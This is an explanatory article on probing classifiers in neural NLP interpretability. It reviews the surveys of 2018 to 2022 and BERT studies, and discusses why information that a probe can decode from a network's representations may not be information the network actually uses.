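# What Probing Classifiers Can and Cannot Show: The Surveys of 2018 to 2022 and the Gap Between Decodable and Used Information

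## What is a probing classifier, and what was it meant to show?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of a text, such as the part of speech of each word, from the internal activations of a neural network. The network itself stays fixed. If the probe predicts the property well, the activations must carry some information about it. In the late 2010s this became the usual way to study what a network had learned about language, and between 2018 and 2022 a series of surveys and critical papers examined how much a good score proves. The main concern was that a probe can find information that the network doesn't use.

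Older language-processing systems relied on features that people had chosen and named, such as word classes, and an engineer could in principle look up how much weight the system gave each one. A neural network instead maps text to output through long vectors of unlabelled numbers. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) describe much of the analysis work of those years as an attempt to find out how networks capture the categories used in older systems, and probing as the most common approach.

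### Running a probing experiment

Take part-of-speech tagging, which means marking each word of a text as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Suppose somebody wants to know whether a network that translates English into French has picked up these categories, although nobody ever showed it a tag. The steps are roughly these:

1. Train the network on its original task, here translation.
2. Freeze it, so that none of its weights change from now on.
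3. Run it on a second body of text, in which every word already has a part-of-speech label.
4. Record the vector that the network computes for each word.
5. Train the probe to predict the label from the vector.
6. Report the probe's accuracy on labelled words that played no part in its training.

In step 4, the experimenter can probe any layer of the network or all of them. Layers are the stages in which a network computes its output, and each one turns the vectors from the layer below into new ones. The vector for a word or sentence at a given layer is its representation there.

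Most of the evidence in this literature comes from two kinds of network. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running state forward. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, processes all the words of a passage together and was trained largely to predict words that had been masked. Both produce contextual embeddings, in which the vector for a word depends on the words around it. Older, static embeddings have one fixed vector per word form. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, gives the example of the verb "put", whose present and past forms look alike, so a probe with only the static vector must assign the same tense every time.

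The simplest probes are linear. For each tag $c$, the probe computes a weighted sum $f_c$ of the numbers in the representation, then predicts the tag with the highest sum. Köhn proves that such a probe divides the space of vectors into convex regions, one for each tag. High accuracy then means that the nouns lie together in one region and the verbs in another, which is a fairly strong claim about how the embeddings arrange words. A multilayer perceptron adds one or more intermediate layers, with a non-linear function, between the representation and the prediction, so it can separate classes that no flat boundary can.

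Either sort of probe typically learns by lowering its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the training examples, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag. The loss on a single example is about 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9 and about 3.3 bits when $p$ is 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. Accuracy measures only how often the probe's top prediction is right.

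### From word vectors to "diagnostic classifiers"

Köhn trained linear probes on six kinds of static embedding in seven languages. The probe received only the vector of a single word and had to predict properties such as the word's part of speech, gender, case, number or tense. On part of speech, embeddings from the skip-gram algorithm scored 94.4%. Köhn criticized existing evaluations because a parser that uses embeddings gives little insight into what they contribute. He called his method simply evaluation by classification tasks. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues also trained classifiers on static embeddings that year, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names the two papers as perhaps the first that fit the framework.

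Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the idea to translation networks in 2016. As Belinkov and Glass describe the experiment, the team ran an English-to-French network and an English-to-German network on annotated text, then trained a logistic regression (a linear probe) on the hidden states. They found local syntactic features in the lower layer and more global ones in the upper layer. Alain and Bengio proposed the same method for computer vision around the same time.

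Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, studied vectors that represent whole sentences. Their "auxiliary prediction tasks" were to recover the length of a sentence, whether a given word occurred in it, and which of two words came first. The probe got the word order right in 91% of cases with the best LSTM representations and in 70% with a plain average of static word vectors, where chance was 50%. The 70% is surprising because averaging discards word order. They suggest that some words tend to come before others in natural language. The probe also received the vectors of the two words, so it could exploit that tendency with little help from the sentence vector.

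The name that became standard comes from *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, in which Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten "probing tasks" with 100,000 training sentences each. The tasks included predicting a sentence's length, predicting the depth of its parse tree, and detecting whether the experimenters had swapped two of its clauses. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used "diagnostic classifiers", a term from their 2016 workshop paper. They had the more ambitious aim of testing hypotheses about the procedure a network follows.

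### What the score depends on

Yonatan Belinkov, who had co-written several of the early probing papers, later set the parts of such an experiment out in one notation.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the tagging example |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | original model, which maps an input $x$ to an output $y$ | the translation network |
| $\mathcal{D}_O$ | original dataset | pairs of English and French sentences |
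| $f_l(x)$ | representation of $x$ at layer $l$ of $f$ | the vector for a word at, say, layer 2 |
| $g$ | probe, which maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$ | the classifier that predicts the tag |
| $\mathcal{D}_P$ | probing dataset | text with a tag on every word |

Belinkov writes the probe's score as $\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$ because papers tended to report it as a fact about $f$ alone, when it depends on all four terms.

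Scores on the tree-depth task of Conneau and colleagues varied widely with the model being probed. They trained a bidirectional LSTM on English–French translation and combined its states into one sentence vector in two ways. Keeping the last state gave 42.4%, and keeping the maximum of each dimension gave 51.7%, although only $f$ had changed. When they kept the maximum but trained the model on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), the score fell to 41.6%. Training it to write out parse trees instead gave 63.8%, but they think this result is probably an artifact, since the same parser had produced both the training trees and the probing labels.

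Results also depend on the probe and the probing dataset. Belinkov and Glass report that deeper classifiers generally score higher than simple ones, though the ranking of the networks under study stayed the same in the few studies that compared them. When Adi and colleagues drew the absent words for their word-content task at random from the whole corpus, the classifier tended to memorise which words were usually present and which were usually absent, so it didn't need to relate the word to the sentence. They fixed this by choosing absent words that were present in other examples.

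Behind the accuracy figure lies a quantity from information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With $\mathbf{z}$ for the tag and $\mathbf{h}$ for the representation,

$$I(\mathbf{z};\mathbf{h}) = H(\mathbf{z}) - H(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{h}),$$

where $H(\mathbf{z})$ is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and $H(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{h})$ is what remains once the representation is known. Belinkov notes that one can view training a probe as estimating this quantity. The link is the cross-entropy loss. No probe can push its expected loss on fresh text below $H(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{h})$, so subtracting the loss from $H(\mathbf{z})$ gives a floor for the mutual information. If four tags are equally common, $H(\mathbf{z})$ is 2 bits, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.5 bits shows that the representation carries at least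 1.5 bits about the tag. A better probe might reveal more.

### Four readings of a high score

The early papers drew at least four different conclusions from good probing accuracy, often without marking the difference.

One claim based on probe performance was that the representation is good. Belinkov quotes a 2017 paper on morphology in translation networks, of which he was the lead author, that took the probe's performance "as a proxy to the quality of the extracted representations". But the representations that do best on probes may not be the most useful in practice. Conneau and colleagues found that training on translation gave better results across their probing tasks than training on natural language inference, yet the inference-trained encoders did best on practical applications such as sentiment classification.

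A more modest conclusion was that the property is present. Köhn wrote that word embeddings are "able to capture a range of syntactic and morphological information", and high accuracy on unseen words supports that kind of claim. Concluding that a property is absent because a probe fails to predict it is less secure. Adi and colleagues started from the premise that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property, it "is not encoded in the representation", or at least not in a useful way. Results from Conneau and colleagues support that qualification. One of their LSTM encoders had been trained to reproduce its input sentence, so its vectors ought to hold the words, but a multilayer perceptron was right only 17.5% of the time when identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. They suggest that the information may be there in a complex form that their probe could not easily extract.

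Probing results were also taken to show that a property is easy to extract. Conneau and colleagues took a successful tense classifier to mean that the encoder was "storing readable tense information", and Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), whom Belinkov quotes, wrote of "testing for extractability of semantic information". This claim depends on the choice of probe, because a multilayer perceptron may easily extract a property that a linear probe cannot.

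The boldest conclusion was that the network uses the property. Hupkes and colleagues trained a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, to compute the value of bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), one symbol at a time. They considered two procedures the network might follow. The recursive procedure works out the innermost bracket first, so after the 3 it holds −1. The cumulative procedure keeps a running total for the whole expression, so after the 3 it holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. They trained linear probes to predict each procedure's intermediate values from the hidden states. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.95 for the cumulative procedure and 0.52 for the recursive one.

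They wrote that accurate prediction indicates that the information is "indeed computed by the network", and concluded that the GRU gets its answers by following something close to the cumulative strategy. Because they compared rival hypotheses, this is stronger evidence than a single accuracy figure, but it is still indirect. The fit was poor for expressions that branch to the right, which should be easy for the cumulative procedure, and they did not alter the hidden state to see whether the answer changed. They recognized part of the problem and chose a linear probe so that it would only read information out. They warned that a more complex probe "bears the risk that the classifier infers features that are not ...".

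Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between decodable and used properties. A property is *decodable* if some probe can predict it from the representations more accurately than a stated baseline. It is *used* if it has a causal effect on the network's own output. Belinkov and Glass pointed out in 2018 that a property can be decodable without being used.

### Is 87.8% a high score?

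Even to claim that information is decodable, researchers need something to compare the probe's score with. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probing experiment with a performance of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low.

The simplest comparison is with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the representation and always predicts the most frequent class in training. If 85% of the words in the probing dataset were nouns, an accuracy of 87.8% would be a poor result. Adi and colleagues report a majority baseline of 20.1% for their sentence-length task, which has eight classes. Köhn notes that the baseline was fairly high for some of his tasks because they had few classes.

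A stricter comparison is the untrained baseline, in which the experimenter gives the same network random weights and probes it in the same way. Whatever the probe achieves there must come from something other than training on the original task, such as the input word vectors, the architecture or the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang later used control tasks to try to isolate this last source.

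Conneau and colleagues report a score very close to the one in Belinkov's hypothetical example. Their convolutional encoder, trained on English–French translation, reached 87.9% on predicting the tense of a sentence's main verb. The majority baseline was 50%, but the same encoder with random weights reached 78.2%, and an average of static word vectors reached 89.1%. One of the researchers checked 200 of the parser's tense labels by hand and found only 85% correct, so the supposed ceiling was lower than both trained scores. The averaged vectors did so well because the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in 95.2% of the test sentences. A probe could therefore get close to a perfect score by counting the verbs in each tense, without any information about which verb was the main one.

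## How did the surveys of 2018 to 2022 classify ways of analysing language models?

By 2018 researchers had many ways of studying a language model besides probing, and over the next few years several surveys tried to organise them. Some surveys sorted research questions, while others sorted explanations or methods for finding important neurons. These choices affected where the surveys placed probing, and whether they counted a probe as an explanation of a model or only as a description of its representations.

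### Themes of research

Belinkov and Glass released the earliest of these surveys as a preprint in 2018 and published it in a journal in 2019. They divide the literature into five themes, and place probing under the theme of what linguistic information a network captures. The other themes are visualisation, challenge sets (test sentences that target particular phenomena), adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that make a network change its answer) and explanations of individual predictions. A short section on "other methods" covers the remaining work.

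The themes overlap. Around 1990, Elman clustered words by the hidden states of a recurrent network and found that the clusters corresponded to lexical categories. Belinkov and Glass discuss this work under visualisation, but they also treat it as a precursor to the search for linguistic information.

They further sort that first theme by method of analysis, linguistic phenomenon and network component. Some of the methods do not use a classifier. Qian and colleagues correlated the activations of a recurrent network with depth in a syntactic tree. Alishahi and colleagues took representations of three phonemes, A, B and X, from a speech model and checked whether X lay closer to A or to B. The phenomena range from sentence length to meaning, and for speech models they include the speaker's accent. The components include word embeddings, hidden states and attention weights, which determine how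 much one position in a text contributes to the vector for another.

The translation experiment by Shi, Padhi and Knight fits this scheme neatly. Their method was a linear probe. The phenomenon was syntax, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, list the five properties that the team tried to predict:

- the part of speech of each word
- the smallest phrase that contains the word
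- the sequence of phrases at the top level of the sentence
- tense (past or non-past)
- voice (active or passive)

The component was the encoder, the part of the network that processes the English sentence. None of these three entries refers to the French or German output. The scheme has entries for which information the team found and where, but none for how the network used it.

Experiments that alter a network had no theme of their own either. Belinkov and Glass describe one such experiment while discussing the limitations of probing, and they put erasure studies under "other methods". In one erasure study, Li and colleagues erased single dimensions of word embeddings or hidden states and measured how the probabilities of the network's output labels changed.

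### Structure and behaviour

*Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP* (Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick, 2020), a tutorial at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), drew mostly on the earlier survey but used broader categories. Structural analysis examines a network's components and the information in them, mainly through probing. Behavioural analysis draws conclusions from the network's answers to carefully chosen inputs. The third part of the tutorial covers visualisation, mainly as a quick way to generate hypotheses that one of the other approaches can then test.

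In one of the tutorial's examples of structural analysis, probes predicted morphology, such as the tense of a verb or the number of a noun, better from the lower layers of a translation network. Yet deeper networks translate better, which raised the question of what the upper layers contribute. Further probes predicted syntactic and semantic relations between words better from the upper layers. This plausible answer shows why researchers found layer comparisons attractive, but the probes alone can't show that the syntactic information in the upper layers improves the translations.

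A behavioural experiment starts from a model's outputs. Madsen and colleagues describe one by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen on natural language inference. McCoy's team suspected that models accept a conclusion whenever all its words occur in the premise, so they built a dataset called HANS in which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT scored 83% on the dataset that supplied its training examples, but only 17% on these word-overlap cases, and 5% and 17% on two related patterns. The errors are direct evidence of how the model behaves, obtained without a probe.

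Belinkov and colleagues see a practical advantage in behavioural tests, which can show whether a model uses a feature in the right way. They also point out that these tests give little insight into how the model solved a task or why it failed. HANS, for example, shows that BERT acts as if it followed a shortcut, but does not locate the shortcut in the network. A probe can locate information but does not show what role it plays in the output. At the end of their tutorial, they list the connection between the structure of representations and a model's decisions as an open question.

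*Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models* (2021), another tutorial from the following year, draws the boundary slightly differently. It treats "structural analysis" as a synonym for "representation analysis", and groups behavioural studies with methods that measure how important an input feature or a neuron is for a prediction. This places probing with the study of what a network has learned, separate from the study of what drives its predictions.

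### Explanations for a user

Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) have no category for probing in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*. They focused on explaining to an end user how a model arrived at a result. They searched the titles of papers from four major conferences between 2013 and 2019 for terms such as "explainability" and "interpretability", found 107 papers, and kept the 50 that fitted this aim.

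"A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing" (2020) classifies explanations in two ways. An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model's whole predictive process. It is self-explaining if the model produces it along with the prediction, as a decision tree does, and post-hoc if it needs an extra step afterwards. Of the 50 papers the survey reviews, 35 were local and self-explaining, 11 local and post-hoc, three global and post-hoc, and one global and self-explaining.

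By these definitions a probe seems global, because it summarizes many examples, and post-hoc, because researchers train it after the network. However, Danilevsky and colleagues exclude explanations that help people understand a model's behaviour in general. Shi, Padhi and Knight's *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* appeared at one of the four conferences in 2016. Its title contains none of the search terms that Danilevsky and colleagues give as examples, and the paper would probably have fallen outside their scope anyway.

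In the survey by Danilevsky and colleagues, the method most similar to probing is the surrogate model, a second and usually simpler model that stands in for the one under study. A surrogate is trained to reproduce the original model's predictions, whereas a probe is trained on external labels, such as a linguist's part-of-speech tags. A good surrogate therefore matches the original's output, though Danilevsky and colleagues warn that it may do so by a completely different mechanism. A probe can be accurate without matching the original's output. For example, it could predict tense perfectly from the encoder of a translation model that gets every tense wrong.

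Madsen and colleagues cover a wider range of methods, though only post-hoc ones, and arrange them in a grid. The rows show what a method communicates, ordered roughly from least to most abstract, and the columns show how much information about the model the method needs. Of the ten rows, five hold local explanations, such as highlighting the input words that mattered most, one holds explanations of a whole output class, and four hold global explanations. Probing is in the global row for "linguistic information", the second most abstract row after "rules".

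Within that row they distinguish behavioural from structural probes, and both names can be misleading. Their "behavioral probes" include the HANS test, which involves no probing classifier. They use "structural probe" for probing classifiers in general, but Hewitt and Manning had used it in 2019 for one method of recovering parse trees from representations.

Madsen and colleagues therefore count a probe as an explanation. In their guide to the rows, they pair this row with the question of what linguistic information the model uses. They claim less when they describe structural probes, saying that these methods show an alignment between a model's representation and a linguistic one. Such an alignment means that a property can be decoded from the representation, but not that the model uses it.

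They discuss this problem using two standards for judging explanations. An explanation is human-grounded if people find it useful, and functionally grounded if it accurately reflects the model. More abstract explanations tend to be easier to understand but may reflect the model less accurately. Behavioural tests generally raise no concern about functional grounding, since these tests simply evaluate the model. For structural probes, they report a growing concern that a complex probe with high-dimensional inputs and enough training data could learn almost anything from any representation. If so, they write, probing would not give functionally grounded explanations. They find it worrying that so few researchers had checked whether this happens.

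### One neuron at a time

Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, surveyed a newer line of work called neuron analysis, which examines how knowledge of a concept is spread across a vector. They distinguish it from representation analysis, which measures how much of that knowledge the whole vector holds. They define a neuron as a single dimension of the output of any component. A layer of the smaller standard version of BERT has 768 neurons. The Shi experiment used whole hidden states, so it is an example of representation analysis and falls outside the survey's main subject.

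Experimenters can also use probing to rank neurons rather than to produce an accuracy figure. They train a linear probe for a concept, such as past-tense verbs, then look at the weight the probe gives to each neuron. A larger weight counts as a sign that the neuron matters more for the concept.

The ranking depends on how the experimenter trains the probe. A common precaution is to add a penalty on the weights to the loss:

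$$\text{loss} + \lambda_1 \sum_i |w_i| + \lambda_2 \sum_i w_i^2,$$

where $w_i$ is a weight on neuron $i$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. The absolute-value penalty (L1) pushes most weights to zero, so the list tends to contain a few specialised neurons. The squared penalty (L2) encourages the probe to share weight among correlated neurons, which suits a search for groups. Dalvi and colleagues used both together, a combination known as elastic net. Two teams could therefore study identical activations and report different "important" neurons.

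Sajjad and colleagues sort the methods into five groups: visualisation, corpus-based, probing-based, causation-based and miscellaneous. They compare the methods on seven attributes. Probing does well on several because it scales to many neurons and doesn't need a person to inspect them, though it needs labelled data. They mark probing "no" on causation, which they define as whether the interpretation is connected with the model's prediction.

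In their main comparison, only two methods get a "yes". One is ablation, in which the experimenter sets a neuron to zero or another fixed value and measures the change in the model's performance. The other is knowledge attribution, which uses gradients to find the neurons that contribute most to the prediction of a fact. Both methods can find neurons that matter for a prediction, but neither reveals which concepts those neurons have learned.

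In at least one case, a neuron's importance for predicting a linguistic label was a poor guide to its importance for the model. Dalvi and colleagues compared the top neurons for linguistic concepts with neurons they had ranked without any linguistic labels. The model's performance was more sensitive to the second set, in which word position, conjunctions and punctuation were prominent.

### Does a probe explain the model?

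| Survey | What it sorts | Place of probing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Glass | Research themes; within linguistic information, also method, phenomenon and component | Main method for finding linguistic information | A separate theme for interventions |
| Belinkov and colleagues | Structural and behavioural analyses, plus visualisation | Main method of structural analysis | Most work on explaining single predictions |
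| Danilevsky and colleagues | Explanations: local or global, self-explaining or post-hoc | None | Accounts of a model's general behaviour |
| Madsen and colleagues | Post-hoc explanations, by abstraction and by information needed | A global explanation | Models that are interpretable by design; detailed coverage of probing |
| Sajjad and colleagues | Methods of neuron analysis, by seven attributes | One of five groups, marked "no" for causation | Detailed coverage of whole representations |

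Part of the disagreement is over the word "explanation". Suppose a network translates an English sentence and puts the verb in the past tense. A probe on the encoder doesn't show why the network chose that tense, which is the sort of question Danilevsky and colleagues care about. The probe does partly show which distinctions the encoder's states preserve, and Madsen and colleagues are willing to call a summary of that kind a global explanation.

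The surveys also disagree substantively about whether an account of a model has to be tied to its output. Sajjad and colleagues make this tie an explicit attribute. Belinkov and Glass separate the explanation of predictions from the study of linguistic information, which has a similar effect. A probing score cannot justify the label "explanation" when the label comes with a claim about what the model uses, as it does in the grid of Madsen and colleagues. It is safer to call probing a description of the representations.

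The surveys had even more trouble classifying work that combined description with intervention. Bau and colleagues looked for neurons that behaved similarly across separately trained translation networks, then changed the activations of some of them to alter the tense of the translation. Belinkov and colleagues report a 67% success rate for changing tense and present the experiment as a causal alternative to ordinary probing. Belinkov and Glass had listed the work under "other methods". Sajjad and colleagues place the search for neurons in their miscellaneous group, mark it "no" for causation, and discuss changing the tense separately as an application.

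Later reviews covered narrower subjects. In 2025, López-Otal and colleagues published a systematic review, cited in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), of the linguistic interpretability of Transformers, the type of network to which BERT belongs. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews only research on syntactic knowledge in Transformer language models, and only for text. Belinkov and Glass had included syntax as one of several phenomena within their first theme, and had also covered recurrent networks and speech models. *The Grammar of Transformers* warns that its findings may not fully generalize to recurrent networks. Likewise, the early probing results from LSTMs, which are recurrent networks, may not fully generalize to Transformers.

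## What did the 2020 review of BERT research conclude from probing?

In *A Primer in BERTology*, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) reviewed over 150 studies of BERT. They concluded that its representations hold a surprising amount of information about syntax, meaning and the world, but they suspected that BERT doesn't rely on all of it. Some of the results behind that suspicion are weaker than their summary suggests, and later experiments on word order made their conclusions harder to interpret.

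Researchers pre-train BERT on masked words, then usually fine-tune it by adding a small output layer and training the model further on a specific task, such as answering questions. Fine-tuning normally changes BERT's own weights too, so a probe on a pre-trained model and a test of a fine-tuned one examine different networks, which matters when their results seem to conflict.

### What the studies found

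Rogers and colleagues drew on three main kinds of evidence: fill-in-the-blank tests, analyses of attention weights, and probing classifiers. In a fill-in-the-blank test, the experimenter masks a word and looks at the probabilities that BERT assigns to possible replacements. Each layer of BERT has several attention heads with their own weights, so researchers can check whether a particular head links verbs to their objects.

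Probes gave the most favourable results on syntax. They detected parts of speech and short phrases, and Hewitt and Manning learned a linear transformation of BERT's word vectors from which they could recover dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, such as an object to its verb. Attention weights were less informative. Htut and colleagues could not extract full trees from attention heads even when they supplied the correct root of each tree, though some heads put more weight than a baseline on the objects of verbs. In fill-in-the-blank tests, Goldberg found that BERT took subject–verb agreement into account, even in meaningless sentences.

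Most studies located syntactic information mainly in the middle layers, but they agreed less about the details. Tenney and colleagues found that basic syntax appeared early and meaning later, while Liu and colleagues got their best results for parts of speech and short phrases from the middle layers. Jawahar and colleagues placed semantic features in the higher layers, but Rogers and colleagues point out that performance peaked at the last layer on only one of that study's semantic tasks. On three others, it peaked around the middle and then dropped considerably.

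Tenney's probes for meaning detected entity types and semantic roles (who did something, and to whom). BERT represented numbers poorly, partly because it splits similar numbers into different pieces. To test world knowledge, researchers relied more on having BERT fill in blanks than on probes. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT was competitive with methods that use a knowledge base for some types of fact. However, Forbes and colleagues found that it could not combine such facts. It could predict that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but not that houses are bigger than people.

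### Did BERT's predictions survive shuffled words?

Rogers and colleagues contrast the evidence that BERT encodes syntax with a claim that it is insensitive to malformed input. They write that its predictions "were not altered" even by shuffled word order, truncated sentences, and removed subjects and objects. They cite Ettinger's *What BERT is not* (2019), but her results don't support so strong a statement.

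Ettinger took her test items from psycholinguistic experiments. One set has 34 items of two sentences each, with the last word missing. In one item, a man complains that a kiss left a red colour on his face and asks the woman to stop wearing something, and the expected word is "lipstick". BERT-large ranked the expected word first in 35.3% of the items. The average share fell to 17.4% when Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, to 17.6% when she cut the second sentence to the two words before the blank, and to 10.0% when she did both.

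She concluded that BERT uses word order. The size of each drop is uncertain, since 35.3% of 34 items is only 12. BERT still answered some items correctly after the changes, often because they contained a telltale word, such as "touchdown" where the answer was "football".

The claim about removed subjects and objects fits BERT-base, the smaller version, better than BERT-large. Ettinger used 88 items such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had", where a likely next word is "served". She removed a noun by replacing it with "one" or "other". BERT-base had an expected verb among its top five predictions for 27.3% of the original items, 26.1% without the object and 22.7% without the subject. For BERT-large, the figure fell from 37.5% to 18.2% without the object and 21.6% without the subject.

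Rogers and colleagues were right about negation, at least in simple sentences. Both versions of BERT gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". Across the whole set of simple sentences, they gave the true completion the higher probability in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negative ones. In more natural sentences, such as statements about how hard smokers find it to quit, BERT-large gave the true completion the higher probability for every negative item. Ettinger suspects that such statements are more common in the training text. The failure on simple sentences doesn't conflict with the recovery of syntax trees, because a tree shows where "not" attaches but not how it affects the truth of a sentence.

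### Did new names change 85% of predictions?

Probes for named entities, which predict what type of thing a phrase refers to, such as a person or a place, score well on BERT. But Rogers and colleagues report that replacing names changes 85% of predictions in coreference, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. They say this suggests that BERT does not form a generic idea of named entities.

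The 85% figure comes from Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, where it has a narrower meaning. They tested a BERT model fine-tuned for coreference on 210 documents that mention a person. In each document, they replaced one person's name throughout, trying up to 50 random names, and counted the document as stable only if the output never changed. About 13% were stable. The 85% is therefore roughly the share of documents in which at least one new name changed the output, and most of the predictions in such a document may have stayed the same.

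With 50 attempts per document, even a rare failure is likely to occur at least once. If each new name had an independent 4% chance of changing the output, about 87% of documents would change at least once, because $1 - 0.96^{50} \approx 0.87$. The real chance per name was probably higher, since they report that predictions differed by an average of two clusters of expressions after a replacement.

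The brittleness was still substantial. The model's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 76.5 with the original names, 60.9 with the least favourable ones and 87.9 with the most favourable. But the score of a BERT model for question answering barely changed, from 82.0 to 81.9, so the result does not hold for every BERT model.

In one document, the new name "Sam Rusnock" led the model to merge an ambassador with another man, Speaker Gingrich. This error doesn't contradict the probing results, because a representation could mark both men as people, which is all an entity-type probe needs, without helping the model tell them apart.

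### Incomplete knowledge or unneeded knowledge?

Rogers and colleagues offered two explanations for the apparent conflict over syntax. Either BERT's syntactic knowledge is incomplete, or its tasks don't require it. They thought the second explanation more likely, because extra training on syntax had made little difference to later performance.

That evidence comes from *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?* (Glavaš and Vulić, 2021), which first appeared as a preprint in 2020. Glavaš and Vulić attached a parser to BERT and trained the whole model on sentences with hand-annotated dependency trees. It learned the task well, attaching 91.9% of English words to the correct parent. They then fine-tuned the model on other tasks and compared it with a BERT that had not been trained to parse.

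Accuracy on natural language inference rose from 84.1% to 84.4%, while paraphrase detection fell from 92.4% to 91.9% and questions about social situations from 60.7% to 58.8%. The largest gain was on HANS, the inference test in which matching words is a misleading shortcut, where BERT rose from 53.3% to 56.7%. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training procedure, fell on the same test from 67.4% to 64.5%. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the lack of improvement, because freezing BERT's original weights during the parsing stage and training only small added layers also produced no significant gains.

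These results fit the view that BERT doesn't need syntax, but they fit other explanations equally well. Glavaš and Vulić found that parsing training barely changed the representations in the lower layers, and suggest that BERT had already learned much of what the annotated trees contain. If so, BERT could depend heavily on syntax and still gain nothing from more training on parsing. They also suggest that the trees may have the wrong kind of structure for these tasks, since training on parsing and training on inference changed the upper layers in different ways. Rogers and colleagues therefore made a reasonable guess in preferring "not needed", but the experiment gives it little support.

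Rogers and colleagues make a similar inference from pruning, in which researchers remove parts of a network and measure the damage. Kovaleva and colleagues found attention heads that seemed to encode semantic relations, but disabling those heads might not hurt performance on later tasks. Rogers and colleagues say this suggests that the model doesn't use that knowledge. They also warn that the same information may exist elsewhere in the network, in which case removing a head would not remove it.

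### The limits that the reviewers recognised

Rogers and colleagues are more cautious in a short passage on limitations, where they quote Tenney and colleagues' remark that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". Tenney and colleagues are equally cautious about negative results. Rogers and colleagues also raise the concern about complex probes that Madsen and colleagues reported a year later, asking how far the results of such probes still depend on the original model.

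Different methods can also give contradictory answers. Htut and colleagues found that RoBERTa did worse than BERT with one method of extracting trees and better with another. Rogers and colleagues cite Warstadt and colleagues (2019) for the point that a single test is not enough, although most studies used only one.

Even with a well-chosen probe, results depend on the linguistic formalism behind the labels (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020). Kulmizev and colleagues, cited by Glavaš and Vulić, compared two schemes for drawing dependency trees and found that BERT's representations matched one better than the other. A low score may therefore reflect a mismatch with the annotation. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by measuring how much each word affects BERT's prediction of another, without training a probe. They found some syntactic structure, but it was not very similar to what linguists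 had annotated.

Rogers and colleagues recommended more work on what information BERT uses to make predictions, and noted that far fewer papers had attempted this. They cited amnesic probing as an example, which removes a property from the representations and checks whether performance changes. They also mentioned attempts to measure how easily a probe can extract information, some of which use description length.

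### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether a model needs word order by removing it during pre-training. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, they shuffled the words within every sentence of a training corpus, trained RoBERTa on it from scratch, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary sentences. The model lost an average of only 3.3 points of accuracy across PAWS, a paraphrase test, and most of GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks.

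They also trained models on shuffles that kept some groups of words intact, and on words drawn at random according to their frequency. They then compared three kinds of test.

| Text used in pre-training | Paraphrase test (PAWS) | Parsing probe | Verb agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary sentences | 94.5% | 80.4% | 91.2% |
| Shuffled, with groups of four words kept together | 94.3% | 78.0% | 66.9% |
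| Shuffled word by word | 89.7% | 69.3% | 59.0% |
| Random words | 58.6% | 74.2% | 65.4% |

The parsing probe is a multilayer perceptron that predicts dependency trees. The agreement test needs no probe because it compares the probabilities the model gives to the singular and plural forms of a verb. Guessing would score 50%. Keeping groups of four words together lowered the model's score by only 2.4 points on the probe but by 24 on agreement.

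More surprisingly, the random-word model scored 74.2% on the probe, although its training text contained no information about word order or which words occur together. A probe can evidently reach a fairly high parsing score using other sources, such as the words themselves and its training on annotated sentences.

The agreement test may underestimate the shuffled models, because they had never been trained on normal sentences, while the probe was trained on thousands of them. On another agreement dataset, the word-by-word model scored 68.1%, close to the ordinary model's 68.7%, though results varied widely between runs.

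Sinha and colleagues then shuffled the fine-tuning sentences too. Accuracy dropped noticeably on all but two of the tasks, so the models must have been learning to use word order during fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that word order matters little in pre-training if a model can learn what it needs about order later, and that statistics about which words occur together largely explain RoBERTa's success.

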